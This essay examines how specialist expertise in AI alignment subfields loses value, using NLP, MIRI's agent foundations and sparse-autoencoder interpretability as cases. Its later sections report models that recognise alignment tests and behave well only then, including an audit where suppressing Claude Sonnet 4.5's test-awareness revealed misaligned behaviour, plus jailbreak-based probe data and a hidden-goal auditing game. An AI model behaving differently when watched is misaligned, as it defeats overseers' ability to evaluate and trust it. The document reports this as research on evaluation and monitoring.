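The evidence from mathematics supports fairly broad specialisation. A subfield such as partial differential equations is vast, and Teodoridis and colleagues counted anyone who stayed inside it as a specialist. By a similar standard, someone who works on every part of interpretability would be a specialist. The study therefore gives little support for specialising only in sparse autoencoders. It also measured output over 11 years, which would span many generations of AI models.

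In mechanistic interpretability, a new model with a familiar internal design is mostly competence-enhancing. Anna would have to look for its features from scratch, but her tools and judgement would carry over. A newcomer would have to acquire both while learning about the model. Anna would lose much of this advantage if companies adopted a design her tools could not handle, or if someone found a simple method that let anyone answer her questions.

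Rapid change favours specialists less clearly in evaluations. When models get nearly every question in a test right, the test stops being useful for measuring progress, but the people who wrote it still know how to write a harder one. They also know how earlier tests went wrong, for example because the answers had leaked into the training data. But a model that can tell when it is being tested may behave well in the test and differently elsewhere, which makes experience in designing tests of behaviour less useful on its own. An evaluator who also understands interpretability could look for signs inside the model that it has recognised the test, so this change would favour breadth.

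Agent foundations changes more slowly, since the release of a more capable language model rarely leads directly to a new theorem about ideal agents. If the pattern from mathematics holds, researchers there should gain more from bringing in ideas from other fields, such as economics or logic, than from concentrating on the subfield's own small literature. They would also face less of the competition that hurt American mathematicians, at least while the subfield has so few people. This could change quickly if AI systems began to produce many useful theorems. Specialists would then be best placed to use the new results, but the systems might also be able to do much of their work.

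## How specialist knowledge loses its value

Anna's knowledge can lose its value slowly, as new findings and tools replace a little of it every year (depreciation), or suddenly, when a single event makes her problem or method unimportant (supersession). *The obsolescence of skill* (2002), a chapter in a book on the economics of skills, links a similar distinction to why people earn more as their careers advance. If they earn more because they refine the skills they already have, obsolescence is a matter of luck, since it depends on whether later innovations reward other skills. If they earn more because they keep learning, obsolescence is the counterpart of that learning.

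Anna can make up for depreciation by reading and practising, but this won't protect her from supersession, because learning more about a problem that no longer matters won't make her knowledge useful again.

### A yearly rate of loss

If knowledge loses the same share, δ, of its remaining value every year, the share left after t years is (1 − δ)^t, and half the value is gone after ln(0.5) / ln(1 − δ) years.

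| Yearly loss (δ) | Half-life | Left after four years | Most a researcher can hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13.5 years | 81% | 20 years' worth |
| 10% | 6.6 years | 66% | 10 years' worth |
| 20% | 3.1 years | 41% | 5 years' worth |
| 30% | 1.9 years | 24% | 3.3 years' worth |

The last column assumes that she also learns one year's worth of new material every year. Her total levels off at 1/δ, where she forgets or outgrows as much each year as she learns. Long experience is worth much less when knowledge depreciates quickly. At a loss of 10 per cent a year, someone with 20 years in a subfield holds about two and a half times as much current knowledge as someone with four, but at 30 per cent she holds only about a third more.

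The four layers of expertise can lose value at different rates. If Anna's knowledge of results loses 30 per cent of its value each year and her research taste loses only 5 per cent, then after four years her knowledge will retain about a quarter of its value and her taste about four fifths.

Supersession is harder to see in an average. In a hypothetical subfield, knowledge depreciates by 10 per cent a year, and each year there is also a one in ten chance that some event makes all of it worthless. Across many such subfields, the average value falls by 19 per cent a year, to 43 per cent of the original after four years. No individual specialist is at that average, because about two thirds have knowledge that keeps 66 per cent of its original value and the other third have knowledge that is worth nothing.

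### Measured rates

Economists have used citations to estimate how fast knowledge loses its value, assuming that researchers cite what they still use. In *Obsolescence of knowledge and career publication profiles*, McDowell (1982) compared academic fields to see how much a career interruption harms researchers in each. Deming and Noray (2020) report in *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers* that he found citations decay faster in physics and chemistry than in history and English. In *Knowledge Obsolescence and Women's Occupational Sorting*, McFarland and Pearlman (2020) built a more recent and comprehensive citation dataset to study whether such differences help explain which occupations women enter.

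For inventions, *How High Are the Giants' Shoulders* uses patents and their citations to estimate how quickly new ideas make old ones outdated. The estimated average rate in the 1970s was 2 to 7 per cent a year, a half-life of 10 to 34 years. In some sectors the rate reached 25 per cent, a half-life of about two and a half years.

Citations are an imperfect measure of how much value expertise has lost. Researchers stop citing a result when it becomes irrelevant, but also when it is so well known that it no longer needs a reference. Citations also barely measure an expert's judgement or skill with tools.

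Deming and Noray studied skills more directly, using 22.7 million job advertisements from 2007 and 2019. They counted a skill as new if it appeared in at least 1,000 advertisements in 2019 and was either absent or 20 times less frequent in 2007. In 2019, 47 per cent of advertisements for computer and mathematical jobs listed at least one new skill, compared with less than 20 per cent in education and law. About 16 per cent of the 2007 advertisements for computer and mathematical jobs listed a skill that was obsolete by 2019. Specific software accounted for about a third of the turnover in skills across all jobs.

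In their model, a worker's pay in the second of two periods is w(H + a)(1 − Δ). Here w is the pay for each unit of skill, H is the skill she started with, a is what she has since learned on the job, and Δ is the share of her tasks that change has replaced. Because Δ reduces a as well as H, rapid change also wipes out part of what she learned on the job.

American earnings surveys from 2009 to 2017 fit this model. Computer science and engineering graduates earned about 45 per cent more than other graduates early in their careers, but 33 per cent more by age 50. The premium for business graduates fell from 38 to 20 per cent. Graduates in the life, physical and social sciences earned more relative to other graduates as they got older, though in the life and physical sciences this is partly because so many went to graduate school.

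The premium fell from 45 to 33 per cent over about 26 years, losing little more than 1 per cent of its value a year. The skills probably became outdated much faster, since the computer science and engineering graduates kept learning and many changed jobs. The share working in computing or engineering fell from 59 per cent at age 26 to 41 per cent at 50, almost entirely because people moved into management. Among people with other degrees who worked in science and technology jobs, the premium fell from about 40 to 20 per cent within a decade, losing about 7 per cent of its value a year.

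These figures measure pay rather than impact, and they mostly compare different people at different ages. Their size also depends on the analysis. An earlier version, *STEM Careers and the Changing Skill Requirements of Work* (Deming and Noray, 2018), put the fall for applied science and technology degrees at more than half within the first decade.

No one seems to have measured δ for an alignment subfield. Anna's skill with this year's interpretability software probably depreciates more like a programmer's skills than a historian's, while her grasp of statistics probably depreciates more slowly. But an average from ordinary careers helps little in judging the chance of supersession, which can happen in at least four ways.

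### When a general method replaces specialised ones

Specialists in natural language processing built separate systems for tasks such as translating text and judging whether a review was positive. Large language models then took over most of those tasks.

Christopher Callison-Burch, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, got early access to GPT-3 in 2020 and tried it on the topics of his recent students' dissertations. He told Quanta Magazine (2025), which interviewed 19 current and former researchers, that work that had taken a student five years now seemed reproducible in a month. The rest of the field had the same shock when ChatGPT was released in November 2022. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI recalled that the research problems many people were working on disappeared in a day. Thomas McCoy, a linguist at Yale, said that rivals often make a single project pointless, but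 that ChatGPT did this to entire types of research.

*Paradigm Shift in Natural Language Processing* (2021) found that researchers changed their general approach to a range of language tasks more and more often between 2012 and 2021, especially once they had models pretrained on large amounts of text.

*To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 26 researchers in natural language processing, held between November 2022 and May 2023. The researchers described a recurring cycle. After an important paper, people apply its method to every task they can find. When the easy gains run out, more of them study the method's flaws or try something different, until one of these attempts starts the next cycle. In 2021, 46.7 per cent of papers in the field's main archive cited BERT, a language model Google had released in 2018. A specialist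 in applying the dominant method can therefore publish a lot for a few years, but the next method will make much of what she knows obsolete.

The language specialists lost mainly their tools and the importance of their results. Christopher Potts of Stanford, who had worked on detecting whether a sentence expresses a positive or negative emotion, told Quanta Magazine that such questions had become peripheral. Established researchers often kept their reputations, and some reached a much wider audience. Callison-Burch, for example, was invited to testify before Congress.

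Several researchers also found new uses for their skills:

- Nazneen Rajani worked at Hugging Face, a company that distributes open AI models. Soon after ChatGPT's release, her manager told her that the company had dismissed part of its research team and that she should choose between building large models and training them to follow instructions. She went on to help reproduce ChatGPT in open source, and then founded a company.
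- Beltagy's institute began building large language models from scratch, which led to a fully open model called OLMo.
- Julian Michael, who had been a doctoral student in language processing, became an alignment researcher.

These people could still train a network and tell whether an experiment supported its conclusion. Julie Kallini, who began her doctorate in 2023, drew a similar lesson and made sure she knew the fundamentals of machine learning well.

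Such stories probably make the change look easier than it was. Gururaja and colleagues interviewed only people with at least three publications, and warn that these were people who had succeeded and stayed. Callison-Burch remarked that it helps to have tenure, while students who had already started their dissertations often had to change direction sharply. Liam Dugan, a doctoral student at Pennsylvania, said that nobody he knew had quit, but some students had stopped trying very hard.

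### When an organisation gives up on a programme

Agent foundations researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit most closely associated with the subfield, lost their institutional home because MIRI's leaders stopped expecting alignment research to succeed in time. No new method had made the subfield's results obsolete.

In its January strategy update, MIRI (2024) wrote that it had focused on agent foundations from 2013, then mainly on more engineering-heavy alignment research from 2017 to 2020. After several years of looking for a new direction, it now put policy and communications first. In its end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) wrote that it had made this change because progress had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster". It thought an extinction-level catastrophe extremely likely without an international government effort to suspend frontier AI research.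 It still supported some alignment research.

In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Abram Demski (2024) reported that MIRI had eliminated its agent foundations team and that he had been out of work for a little over a month. The discussions before the decision, and then applications for grants and jobs, had taken much of his research time that year. He was trying to get back to research but had not yet secured funding.

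Ferdinand (1966), in *On the Obsolescence of Scientists and Engineers*, defined obsolescence as a lack of awareness of the technical knowledge relevant to a problem. By that definition Demski was not obsolete, because his knowledge of the results, his mathematical methods and his judgement were as good in August as in January. He had lost his employer and some everyday contact with colleagues. The subfield's best-known organisation had also publicly lost confidence in it, which may have made funders more doubtful. That would reduce the value of a reputation earned there.

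A specialist's output can depend heavily on other people, as evidence from the life sciences shows. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin studied research fields after an eminent scientist died early. The scientist's collaborators contributed fewer articles to the field, although its existing results were unchanged. Outsiders contributed many more, and their articles were disproportionately likely to be highly cited. The end of a leading team could likewise make room for newcomers in agent foundations, but MIRI's explanation for ending its team suggested that the field's work was hopeless, which a scientist's death does not.

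MIRI's staff could not simply apply their expertise to its new goals. On the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader welcomed MIRI's change of strategy but asked whether people recruited for their technical knowledge and their optimism about solving alignment could move to policy and outreach, which may need quite different skills.

The eight people McAleese counted in the subfield were still working in September 2025, more than a year after MIRI closed its team, and Arb Research still listed Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda. One attraction of this work is that a general theory of agents would not depend on any particular model's design, so it would not need replacing whenever companies changed their models.

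The case for continuing depends largely on how much time is left. If a useful theory would take 30 years and dangerous systems will arrive in five, another capable mathematician makes little difference. The case is stronger for someone unsure of both numbers, or who thinks AI systems could soon speed up the mathematics. It would also be stronger if MIRI's campaign succeeded, because a long suspension of frontier research would give theorists the time MIRI thought they lacked.

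### When models outgrow a test

An evaluation can lose its value because the models it measures improve. METR, a nonprofit that tests how well AI systems carry out tasks on their own, estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the figure for GPT-4, released in 2023, at about three and a half minutes. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. METR warns on its page of estimates, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

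The problem comes from the way METR calculates a horizon. It gives a model tasks of many lengths, fits a curve to its successes and failures, and finds the length at which the chance of success is 50 per cent. If the model completes most of the longest tasks, there are few failures from which to estimate that length. The estimate then depends heavily on a few tasks and on the assumed shape of the curve. A correction to the method in March 2026 had already lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 per cent.

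Benchmarks in natural language processing are becoming obsolete faster. One researcher told Gururaja and colleagues that the field spent about 20 years improving its scores at labelling words as nouns, verbs and so on. Researchers now describe new benchmarks as solved within a few years or even months. When asked what "solved" meant, most interviewees said that a dataset could be solved but the underlying problem rarely or never could.

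For the people who built METR's tasks, those tasks and the results at the top of the scale lose some of their value, though the tasks can still distinguish weaker models. The builders keep their skill in building tests, such as measuring how long a task takes an expert, but applying it takes more time as tasks get longer. One person needs two full working days to attempt a 16-hour task and four working weeks for a 160-hour one. If evaluators abandon timed, self-contained tasks, some of this experience will become less useful too.

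### When newcomers crowd the subfield

Anna's knowledge can also lose value because more people have it. Suppose several equally good teams are working on a question, each with the same constant chance of answering it at any moment, and one team alone would need ten years on average. With n teams, the average wait is 10/n years, so a second team brings the answer forward by five years, but an eleventh by only 33 days.

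In this calculation, once there are many teams, doubling their number cuts the time saved by one more team to about a quarter. If the number of teams working on Anna's question grew by 21 per cent a year, McAleese's estimate for technical AI safety, that saving would fall by about a third each year. Even if Anna forgot nothing and every result remained correct, her knowledge would lose value about as fast as knowledge that depreciates by 30 per cent a year.

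The calculation is pessimistic because it assumes that all the newcomers work on the same question, and it ignores any help they give one another. If the number of good questions grows as fast as the number of people, crowding does Anna little harm. More researchers may also use her tools and build on her findings, which would make her earlier work more valuable.

Natural language processing offers some evidence that the supply of good research questions doesn't always grow as fast as the number of researchers. Gururaja and colleagues counted 715 authors at the field's main publication venues in 1980 and 17,829 in 2022. Their interviewees described a growing risk that someone else would publish an obvious idea first. Shared software had also made it easier to reach the frontier of research, and one interviewee said new students now needed a few weeks to get started instead of six months.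 Dugan told Quanta Magazine that a major conference in December 2023 felt as if there were "more people there than good research ideas".

Crowding reduces the value of knowledge and tools that newcomers can pick up quickly. It has less effect on the value of research taste, which takes longer to acquire, and may even increase demand for it. One senior researcher complained to Gururaja and colleagues that most reviewers were now junior people who had not seen the work behind earlier papers. A subfield full of beginners needs people who can tell which of its many results to trust, though they can help only if the beginners listen to them.

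### Refuted or merely dropped

Researchers may abandon a programme because evidence shows that its method does not work or that its problem rests on a mistake. They may also abandon it because money runs out, another method looks more exciting, or they think there is too little time. A specialist loses her job either way, but how much her knowledge could be worth later depends on the reason.

Neural networks, the basis of today's language models, were once out of favour among language researchers. Some of Gururaja and colleagues' interviewees said that funders who wanted quick improvements on benchmarks held neural networks back until 2011. Anyone who took the lack of funding as proof that neural networks didn't work was badly wrong. But specialists in hand-written rules, which statistical methods had displaced by the early 2000s, could also have expected a revival, and large language models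 have only moved the field further from their approach. A specialist therefore can't tell from a long period of neglect whether her approach will recover.

Language models outperformed the separate systems they replaced, which is evidence against those systems as a way to build products but does not answer every question their designers were asking. Anna Rogers, a computer scientist in Copenhagen, told Quanta Magazine that she was unconcerned about the field's future because she did not think it had solved language. McCoy said researchers could now test questions in linguistics that had long been largely philosophical. A specialist who cared about those questions still had work to do, but needed new tools.

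Agent foundations seems to have been dropped rather than refuted. In its end-of-year update, MIRI cited slow progress, but did not report that a central theorem was false or that a theory of ideal agents was impossible. Slow progress is some evidence that the problem is too hard or that researchers have framed it badly, but a sound programme with so few people would probably also progress slowly. If alignment research is too slow to prevent disaster, that is also a reason to doubt the work in larger subfields, including Anna's.

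Knowledge of an abandoned research programme can stay current for years, because a field changes little when few people publish in it. A mathematician who returned to agent foundations after several years might still be mostly up to date, but she would have a harder time finding colleagues and a funder.

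## What interpretability researchers lost and kept after sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) were one of the leading methods in mechanistic interpretability in 2024. By the end of 2025, a Google DeepMind team that had spent much of 2024 on them had deprioritised them and publicly explained why. It is easier to see which parts of SAE researchers' expertise lost value than it is for MIRI's agent foundations team, because SAE researchers compared their method with simpler ones. When MIRI closed the agent foundations team, no experiment had shown that its methods didn't work.

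### How an SAE works

When a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. In the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, which the DeepMind team studied, each list has 3,584 numbers. Researchers want to read concepts from these lists, but a single number often rises for several unrelated things. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that the model represents more concepts than there are numbers in each list, so the concepts have to share them.

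An SAE is a separate network that rewrites one of these lists as a combination of a few simpler parts:

1. The activations, x, go into a wide layer. In one of the team's experiments this layer had about 131,000 units, more than 36 for every number in x. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the activations and outputs zero unless the sum is high enough. In a trained SAE, most units output zero for any given x.
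2. Each unit also has a direction, which is a list of numbers as long as x. The SAE multiplies each unit's output by its direction and adds up the results to produce x̂, its copy of x.

Training adjusts the weights and directions to make the following loss as small as possible, on average, over a large amount of text:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between the activations and the copy. The second penalises the units' outputs, f₁ to fₙ, which pushes most of them to zero. The number λ sets how much sparsity matters compared with accuracy. Researchers usually fix the length of every direction at one, because otherwise the SAE could keep the penalty small by combining tiny outputs with very long directions. Some newer designs penalise the number of active units instead of the size of their outputs.

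Suppose x has two numbers, (3, 4), and λ is 0.1. The SAE has three units with directions A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8).

| Active units | Copy of x | Reconstruction error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| A at 3 and B at 4 | (3, 4) | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| C at 5 | (3, 4) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C at 4.95 | (2.97, 3.96) | 0.0025 | 0.495 | 0.4975 |

C alone copies x as well as A and B do together, with a lower penalty, so training favours C. Reducing C's output slightly lowers the penalty by more than it raises the reconstruction error. If λ were 2, the best output for C would be 4, and the reconstruction error would rise to 1.

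Researchers then look at the texts that activate C. If these are all about French cooking, they label C a French cooking feature. But the loss measures only how accurate the copy is and how few units are active, so researchers can only hope that those units match concepts the model uses.

### Why so many researchers specialised in SAEs

Anthropic's *Interpretability Dreams* (2023) presented superposition as the obstacle researchers had to overcome before they could build much else in mechanistic interpretability. Later that year, the company's *Towards Monosemanticity* used an SAE to extract many understandable features from a small language model. If the method worked on large models too, it might turn any activations into a readable list of concepts, which would help with almost every other question in the subfield. An SAE specialist could therefore expect to build a tool that many others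 would use, as the developers of RLHF had done.

In a 2024 progress update, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind said its two main goals were to study the basic science of SAEs and scale them to larger models. The team also released a large set of trained SAEs for its open Gemma models, which made it easier for outsiders to join the work. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with the team's leader, Neel Nanda, says the subfield grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in about five years.

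SAE research also had a convenient measure of success. Researchers could train a new design and show that it reconstructed activations more accurately than the old one with the same number of active units. A doctoral student could plan a paper around that much more easily than around a vague goal such as understanding a model.

The published evidence was encouraging too. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues mention studies that used SAE features to remove bias from a classifier and to find misaligned features in a model of human preferences. But each study examined a single example in detail, and the studies varied in how rigorously they compared SAEs with other methods. Kantamneni and colleagues found surprisingly few negative results, and someone choosing a specialism in 2024 couldn't tell whether this was because SAEs rarely failed or because researchers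 rarely published the failures.

### The tests that lowered expectations

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at DeepMind reported on whether SAEs helped detect when a user wants a chatbot to do something harmful. They chose this practical task because other people cared about the answer and could measure success without referring to interpretability. They also expected SAEs to do well.

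The team used a linear probe, one of the simplest tools in the subfield, as the comparison. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight learned from labelled examples and adds up the results, and a high total means "harmful". It may learn an accidental difference between the harmful and harmless examples, and then fail when that difference disappears. The team thought a probe restricted to a few meaningful SAE features would be less likely to make this mistake.

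The team trained the probes on 4,046 prompts, many of them deliberately difficult. Some harmful requests came with a jailbreak, text meant to trick the model into complying. Some harmless prompts quoted a dangerous request but only asked the model to count the words in that request. The team then tested the probes on 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks and harmless instructions that were absent from the training prompts. Testing outside the training distribution matters because people who misuse a chatbot will keep inventing new tricks.

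The score is the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

| Probe | Prompts like those in training | New kinds of prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the activations | 1.0 | 0.999 |
| Linear probe on the SAE's copy of the activations | Worse by about 0.002 | Worse by 0.048, or 0.039 after further training of the SAE on chats |
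| About 20 SAE features | Nearly perfect | Distinctly worse than the linear probe |
| A single SAE feature | Much worse than the linear probe | Worse than the linear probe, though sometimes close after further training |

If the losses in the second row are on the same scale as the scores, a probe on the SAE's copy would misrank about 49 in every thousand pairs, compared with about one for a probe on the original activations. The SAE had therefore discarded information needed for the task, though this hardly affected scores on familiar prompts.

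Smith and colleagues could not say why. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would do badly. Or the concepts may be simple, but existing SAEs may not separate them cleanly, which better training could fix.

The SAEs did help the team find a flaw in its data. An early probe relied on a feature that seemed to detect question marks, and the team realised that all the questions were in the harmless set. The team removed this and similar differences before the final comparison, so the linear probe benefited from what the SAEs had revealed. This makes the comparison slightly unfair to SAEs, although Kantamneni and colleagues had found such errors with simpler methods.

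Kantamneni and colleagues also tested SAE probes more widely, on many datasets and under difficult conditions such as scarce or wrong labels. SAE probes sometimes beat simple ones on individual datasets, but having both kinds to choose from gave no better results overall than having only simple probes. Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan worked on both this study and DeepMind's, so the studies are not fully independent.

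Other groups had reported similar disappointments when using SAEs to steer models and to make them forget dangerous knowledge, but Anthropic researchers found that SAEs had a slight advantage in detecting biology-related misuse. Smith and colleagues wrote that no single failure would have been enough to change their plans, because nobody knew which tasks suited SAEs best. They were more worried by the shortage of successes, because if SAEs were a major advance, it should have been fairly easy to find a task where they clearly beat simpler methods. The team made SAE research a lower priority and suggested that the field was investing too much in it, but did not conclude that SAEs were useless.

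### From reconstruction error to proxy tasks

That December, the Google DeepMind team wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had made "significant tactical errors" in 2024 by measuring progress through reconstruction error and sparsity. Its SAEs had improved on these measures, but nobody knew how small the error had to be before an SAE became useful. The team thought it had learned little in the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity* about whether SAEs would make activations interpretable.

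The team now recommends proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks on today's models that stand in for a goal concerning future ones. For example, people who want to evaluate future models need those models to behave in tests as they do elsewhere. Researchers can't study future models yet, but they can take a current model that behaves differently when it detects a test and try to stop it from doing so. The team suggests asking whether success on the proxy task would convince you that you were closer to the goal, and reducing an SAE's reconstruction error fails this check.

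A proxy task can also mislead researchers. Google DeepMind's example is a lie detector that scores perfectly on a benchmark because it detects when a model writes that it should lie. It would miss a model that deceived people without writing this down. Researchers therefore have to keep checking whether the task still represents the goal.

Proxy tasks were part of a larger change of direction. The team stopped aiming to completely reverse-engineer neural networks and began choosing safety problems where its skills gave it an advantage. It also decided to try the simplest methods first and to check after about two weeks whether a new line of exploration was working.

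This is one team's judgement of its own past, in an article meant to persuade others to follow it. The team cannot know how quickly it would have progressed if it had used proxy tasks from the start. But Kantamneni's group reached a similar conclusion in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, warning that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to performance on tasks people care about.

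### What SAE specialists lost and kept

Suppose Anna spent 2024 designing SAEs. Her knowledge of which designs copied a model's activations most accurately at each level of sparsity would have lost the most value, because fewer people had reason to care about it after March 2025. Her knowledge of how SAEs fail would have lasted better, because anyone who still uses them needs to know, for instance, that a feature for a general concept can stay inactive when a more specific feature is active.

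Only some of her methods and tools would have stayed useful. Experience of training very wide SAEs efficiently has few other direct uses. But her practice in reading and changing a large model's activations would also have helped her with probes and steering, and linear probes looked more promising after the same tests that counted against SAEs. Smith and colleagues were surprised by how well the probes worked and expected companies to find them useful as cheap monitors.

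Research taste is harder to classify. The SAE researchers had years of experience and still chose a poor measure of progress, so some of their taste was wrong and had to be corrected. The DeepMind team admits to a bias towards complicated, intellectually satisfying methods. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni's group describes being repeatedly "tricked by promising results" that disappeared when it tried hard to find a strong simple alternative. A researcher who has made this mistake with SAEs is less likely to make it with the next fashionable method, so the specialism's failure improved their taste even though it made two other layers of their expertise less valuable.

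Established researchers seem to have kept their reputations. The DeepMind team chose its new direction itself, and readers thanked Nanda for explaining the change openly. One remarked that most people pivot quietly. But the public accounts come mainly from people who already had secure positions or well-known collaborators, so they are poor evidence of what happened to a student who had published only on SAE design and had to look for a job in the summer of 2025.

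### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

The Google DeepMind team's main example of useful expertise comes from Anthropic, which ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing the model in 2025. By the team's account, the measured rate of misaligned behaviour fell unexpectedly to 0 per cent. Sonnet 4.5 had become much better at recognising tests, and when it recognised one it chose the most ethical action. The tests could therefore no longer show how it would behave when it thought the situation was real.

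A team led by Jack Lindsey at Anthropic dealt with this through steering. The basic method is simple:

1. Run the model on two prompts that differ mainly in whether the situation looks like a test.
2. Subtract the activations for the ordinary prompt from those for the test-like prompt. If they are (2, 1) and (2, 5), the difference is (0, 4). This difference is the steering vector.
3. Run the alignment tests again, subtracting some multiple of the vector from the model's activations as it works.

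Sonnet 4.5 behaved in a misaligned way about 8 per cent of the time when its awareness of being tested was partly suppressed. The DeepMind team reports that the best steering vector came from a single pair of prompts, and that SAEs did no better. The team says that a year earlier it would have expected SAEs to make such steering easier.

DeepMind's researchers consider today's alignment tests highly contrived, so the 8 per cent is not an estimate of how often Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves in ordinary use. The steering vector might also have included concepts related to misbehaviour as well as awareness of being tested, in which case subtracting it could have caused some of the misalignment that it seemed to reveal. The DeepMind team doubts that this happened but says researchers need to check for it. Even so, the audit showed that a score of 0 per cent was poor evidence of alignment, which Anthropic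 needed to know before releasing the model.

The DeepMind team says interpretability researchers were best placed to do this project, even though its main result did not explain how the model works. These researchers were used to changing a model's activations and asking what else a change might have done. The usual alternatives were also weak. A company could write more realistic tests, but Sonnet 4.5 could detect text written by a language model, which rules out most easy ways of producing them.

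However, a method that needs only two prompts is easy to copy. Someone who had never trained an SAE could have made the same vector, though they might not have checked its side effects as well. The audit is therefore good evidence that broad experience with models' internals stays useful, but not that specialising in SAEs for years was a good way to get it, since Anna could have learned to steer models in much less time.

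In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda advises interpretability researchers to look for important problems where they have an advantage, whether or not the work counts as interpretability. The advantages his team lists include skill with model internals, the ability to investigate one puzzling behaviour in depth, and the ability to test several explanations when nobody knows the right answer. The team acknowledges that careful scientists in many fields have the last two, but thinks they are more common among interpretability researchers than among people who build frontier models.

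### The case for continuing

Linear probes can find only what researchers already know to look for, since someone has to supply labelled examples. SAEs need no labels, which makes them more useful for discovery. Researchers have used SAEs to find that models represent whether they know facts about a particular person or thing, and a closely related method to find signs that models plan ahead while writing. In one experiment, a team trained a hidden goal into a model and challenged other researchers to find it, and SAEs helped some of them succeed. This is limited evidence for SAEs, though, because the researchers had access to training data that included some obviously suspicious documents, and they may have used SAEs partly as an elaborate search engine.

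Smith and colleagues still recommended some SAE research, particularly on why SAEs fail at practical tasks and whether researchers can fix this. An SAE specialist could therefore have continued after March 2025, but on a different question from the one most earlier papers had addressed.

Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defends the aim of fully understanding neural networks in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares simple methods with debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. This can work, but each printout reveals little, and the programmer may misunderstand what the program is doing. With a proper debugger, the programmer can see at once which assumptions were wrong. Gao also argues that a fix is more likely to keep working on future models if researchers understand why it works, and that it may otherwise fail without warning.

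Gao argues that ambitious interpretability work does get feedback, because researchers can remove every part of a network that their explanation leaves out and measure how much worse the network performs. He compares his team's newer method with a 2022 explanation of a simple behaviour. The 2022 explanation involved more than two dozen attention heads (components that move information between words) with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in total. The newer method explains behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison isn't exact, because the newer method works on small models that the team trained to be easier to interpret. Gao also says that all existing methods score zero on the strictest existing tests of understanding. He takes this to mean there is plenty of room for measurable progress, though it also shows how far away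 full understanding is.

A reader replied that full understanding is unattainable because no person could keep all the detail of a large model in mind. The reader saw little difference between Gao's programme and the pragmatic one if the aim is only to answer specific questions better, but still wanted people to pursue most of the projects Gao describes, partly because those projects are more likely to apply to very different AI systems. The DeepMind team calls complete reverse-engineering one bet among several and accepts that it might work with more time.

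The way researchers judged SAEs is also open to objection. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that interpretability methods have extra overhead but must compete with methods that don't look inside the model. The methods that score well survive, and they may not be the ones that produce understanding. This is a fair worry about relying only on proxy tasks, and the wider dispute over curiosity-driven research is partly about it. It is a weaker defence of SAEs in particular, because linear probes and steering also work on a model's internals and still did better than SAEs.

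### Whether specialists could have seen it coming

One commenter on the DeepMind team's December article called the outcome "entirely foreseeable" and blamed the field's worship of geniuses, especially Chris Olah, who leads interpretability research at Anthropic. The commenter is almost certainly Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, because the comment mentions the writer's own decision to leave interpretability out of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a 2021 paper Hendrycks led, and links to an article he co-wrote.

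Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, compare neural networks with the weather, which meteorologists predict without following every molecule. They doubt that anyone could compress the behaviour of a leading model, whose weights can fill terabytes, into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. A summary would also leave out rare cases, where many of the dangers lie.

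They also list earlier disappointments, including the saliency map, which highlights the parts of an input that seem to have influenced a decision. A 2020 paper found that these maps hardly changed when researchers replaced some of a network's layers with random numbers, which suggests that the maps revealed little about what the network had learned. Anna, who habitually tries methods on a random network, would have caught this. Someone who knew this history in 2023 had good reason to demand similar checks of SAEs.

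The direct replies to the comment mostly discussed whether a few great individuals shape history, not whether the failure was foreseeable. *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a debate held soon after the first SAE results, contains a better answer to Hendrycks. A sceptical participant thought current work was far from useful, but said it was hard to be very confident that a new field would fail, and found the early SAE results mildly encouraging. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts of Stanford gives examples of interpretability leading to better AI systems. In 2013, for instance, two researchers used a new way of explaining an image classifier to build one of the best classifiers of the time.

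Hendrycks had been sceptical of interpretability for years, and he was right that researchers put too much into SAEs. But nobody could have predicted from general doubts about the subfield that SAEs in particular would do worse than linear probes. Hendrycks favours representation engineering, which studies and changes patterns of activity across many neurons. Steering Sonnet 4.5 was work of this kind, so the audit supports that approach. It also shows that skill with a model's internals was worth having.

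For a specialist, it matters more that researchers could test for the weakness of SAEs. Someone could have run much of the March 2025 comparison in 2024, perhaps on a smaller model, because linear probes were an old method that took little compute and SAEs for language models had been available since late 2023. Anna needed only to run the comparison, without predicting its result, before spending another year on better reconstruction.

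### When a cheaper method does the same job

SAE probes with about 20 features detected harmful intent well. If linear probes had not existed, the DeepMind team might have announced a success and hired more SAE specialists. The value of a specialist's method therefore depends on what else can do the same job, and can fall even while the method improves.

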